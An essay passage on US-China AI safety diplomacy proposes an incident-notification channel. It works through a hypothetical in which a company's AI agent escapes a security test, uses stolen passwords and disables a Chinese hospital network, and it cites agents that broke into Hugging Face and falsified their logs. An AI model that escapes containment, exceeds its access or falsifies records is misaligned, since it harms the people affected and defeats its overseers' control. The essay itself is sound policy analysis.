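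Much of the Track II dialogue's work concerned vocabulary. CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), says that the centre's experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that the two sides reached a joint interpretation of 25. The first six they discussed were weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. For the glossary, they compared definitions published by each government's agencies, according to Hass and Kahl in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. An incident channel would need the same exercise for words such as "agent", "incident" and "contained", since a Chinese official who reads that an agent is "contained" must know whether it has stopped running or only stopped spreading.

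By April 2024 the participants had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, seven months before Biden and Xi said so in Lima. The leaders may have reached that view independently. Hass's colleague R. David Edelman describes the advantage of such talks as "total deniability", because officials can pick up an idea that has worked or ignore one that has not. He and Hass attribute the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust.

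Scientists have a separate forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by the US-based Safe AI Forum. China Focus lists five sessions, starting in October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants named five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including systems that copy themselves without human approval and systems that help develop weapons. The Shanghai session in July 2025 dealt with AI that deceives its operators. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao attended. These statements bind no government or company, but they show that scientists in both countries take loss of control seriously, a risk that the Chinese officials in Geneva had dismissed as academic.

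Another series of talks has tested what happens when one side claims an accident. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes an exercise in which a faulty algorithm causes one imaginary country's AI weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants quickly saw that neither side would believe the other's claim of an accident. A former senior US official called this an "eye-opener" for the Chinese group, which had preferred to discuss broad principles. The participants then began drafting standards for investigating accidents, including how a country could be sure the other had repaired a faulty system before using it again.

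### A hospital network fails during a blockade drill

The problem in the exercise would be harder to solve in a real crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article by researcher Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. LaRoche finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents entered the other's sensitive infrastructure.

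Suppose the PLA is practising a blockade of Taiwan's ports. At 2 a.m. in Beijing, a hospital network in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, can no longer read its patient records and has to divert ambulances. An American company's AI agent has escaped from a security test and caused the failure, but the hospitals' engineers can see only that the traffic comes from servers in the United States. China would base much of an attack on Taiwan in Fujian, so Chinese commanders have reason to suspect the US military.

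**The company calls Washington.** By 3 a.m. the company has noticed that its agent is outside the test. No federal law currently requires it to report this, so the example assumes a new rule that it must phone a government duty desk within an hour. The desk's staff check the company's account against what its cloud provider can see.

**Washington writes to Beijing.** At 3.30 the American desk sends a short text, in English and Chinese, to its contact point at China's internet regulator. Following Qi's template, it could contain:

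- *time window:* the agent left its test at about 1.10 a.m. Beijing time;
- *sector:* health care, possibly others;
- *confidence about the cause:* high that this company's agent is responsible;
- *signs of faked evidence:* none so far, but the checks are incomplete;
- *containment:* the company will shut down the agent's remaining servers at 4.15 a.m.

The message also lists the internet addresses and stolen passwords the agent is using. It does not mention Taiwan, the drill or compensation, any of which would force the Chinese official to consult a superior before replying.

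The Chinese desk confirms within minutes that it has the message, without accepting the explanation. It sends the addresses to the hospital's engineers, who block them, and tells Washington if the agent has appeared anywhere else.

**The American desk informs senior officials separately.** It alerts the White House and the Pentagon because Chinese forces are on alert and may react to the failure. By Sisson's rule, a failure at a power grid or a military command system would justify waking a president, but one at a hospital alone might not. American commanders use the military lines for anything they have to say about the drill itself, so that a dispute over ships does not delay the technical messages.

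**Both governments would wait before speaking in public.** Dong Ting of Tsinghua has proposed that, when AI-generated false content causes a crisis, the two sides take a few hours to consult and verify before responding politically. The same pause would help here. She argues in the Tsinghua collection that a government in a low-trust relationship interprets anything unclear in the worst way. A Chinese spokesman who has accused Washington of attacking a hospital would find it difficult to withdraw the charge later that day.

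The engineers can use the pause to distinguish an accident from an attack. The addresses and passwords are useful evidence of an accident, because an attacker would not normally help the victim block the weapon. If the traffic stops at 4.15, the time given in the message, the Chinese engineers know that the company controls the servers. An agent that has also broken into a library in Ohio and a shop in Brazil, and that started spreading before the PLA announced the drill, looks less like a military operation than one that struck only Fujian.

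Logs should be treated with more caution, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified theirs. Records held by the cloud provider and the hospital would be better evidence than anything the agent could reach.

None of this proves innocence, because a government could disguise an attack as a runaway test and give up the tool once the damage was done. That is why the players in the Track 2 exercise believed nobody. The channel is meant only to give Chinese leaders enough doubt to delay retaliation until morning. Later, an investigation of the kind the Thailand group has drafted could establish how the agent escaped and whether the company had fixed the fault.

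The case would be more awkward if the hospital were in Taipei and the agent were Chinese. People in Taiwan would assume the failure was part of the drill. Beijing considers Taiwan its own territory, so it could claim that nothing had crossed a border and that it owed Washington no notice. Washington could still ask, and pass the answer to Taipei through the American Institute in Taiwan. The drafters could avoid some of this difficulty by defining an incident as an agent entering any network its developer has no permission to use, wherever that network is. That rule would apply in Taipei without either side having to say whether Taipei is abroad.

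### Whether AI talks can be walled off

Harjani wrote a week after the Geneva talks that it was "impossible to fully compartmentalise" a dialogue on an issue like AI from the general state of relations. He was thinking of unrelated disputes as well as related ones, above all American export controls, which might expand to cover software and cloud computing. He expected a second Trump administration to be more aggressive and saw a risk that it would suspend the talks. The talks did lapse, though without an announcement, and the same administration revived them in 2026.

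His argument is convincing about meetings. Officials who are angry about Taiwan or chips will bring that anger to meetings, and their superiors may keep them at home. The argument applies less to a text message about a hospital, which the recipient only has to read. Even so, during a crisis the person at the Chinese desk may fear that a prompt reply to the Americans will look disloyal. Standing instructions to acknowledge every notice without asking permission could help, if leaders approved them in calmer times.

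Harjani proposed keeping other forums available, including the summits on military AI and the UN talks on autonomous weapons. These would help preserve expertise and contacts during a long freeze, but they produce principles and draft rules, and nobody could use them to deliver an urgent warning at short notice.

### If Beijing does not answer

China's habit of not answering stems partly from a preference for building trust before cooperating. Xiao wrote in March that this preference extends to sensitive technology, where setting up a formal mechanism under deep distrust can seem riskier than having none.

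Unlike a telephone call, a written warning can be useful even if nobody responds. When the American ambassador's calls went unanswered in 2001, nothing got through. If the Chinese desk receives a written warning but doesn't reply, the hospital's engineers can still use the addresses in it. Washington would not know whether anyone had read the message, so it might repeat it through Singapore or the embassy.

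This works only for American accidents. If a Chinese agent escaped during the crisis and Beijing said nothing, Washington would have to work out the cause by itself. No technical arrangement can make a government report its own failure. Xiao hopes that exchanges about past accidents will make such reporting a habit, and VOA reported that experts considered an exchange about recent incidents a reasonable aim for the first round of talks.

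### What a protected line gives away

Both governments might resist promising never to cut a line of communication. Beijing would lose an easy way to protest. Some in Washington want more from the talks than warnings. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has written that the goal should include agreements that constrain China's development of AI, along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and contrasts it with Triolo's idea of a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines. A negotiator who wanted McGuire's limits would be reluctant to give Beijing reliable warnings in advance.

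Henry Kissinger complained that guaranteed talks act as a safety valve. If China knew it could always explain an accident, it might rehearse a blockade with less anxiety. Chinese officials could object in turn that American laboratories would take more risks if having to give notice were the only penalty for letting an AI system escape. Both worries are reasonable, but a warning about a hospital would not make a collision between warships less dangerous, and a company whose system escaped would still face its own government and customers.

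Suspending the notice line would also give Beijing less leverage than it seems, because a warning about a Chinese hospital mostly helps China. Beijing could keep the line and still cancel a round of the Super Intelligence Dialogue after an arms sale. A public meeting between ministers might protect the line by giving Beijing something more visible to suspend. American officials would then have to accept the cancellation calmly, because a loud complaint would encourage Beijing to look for something else to cut.
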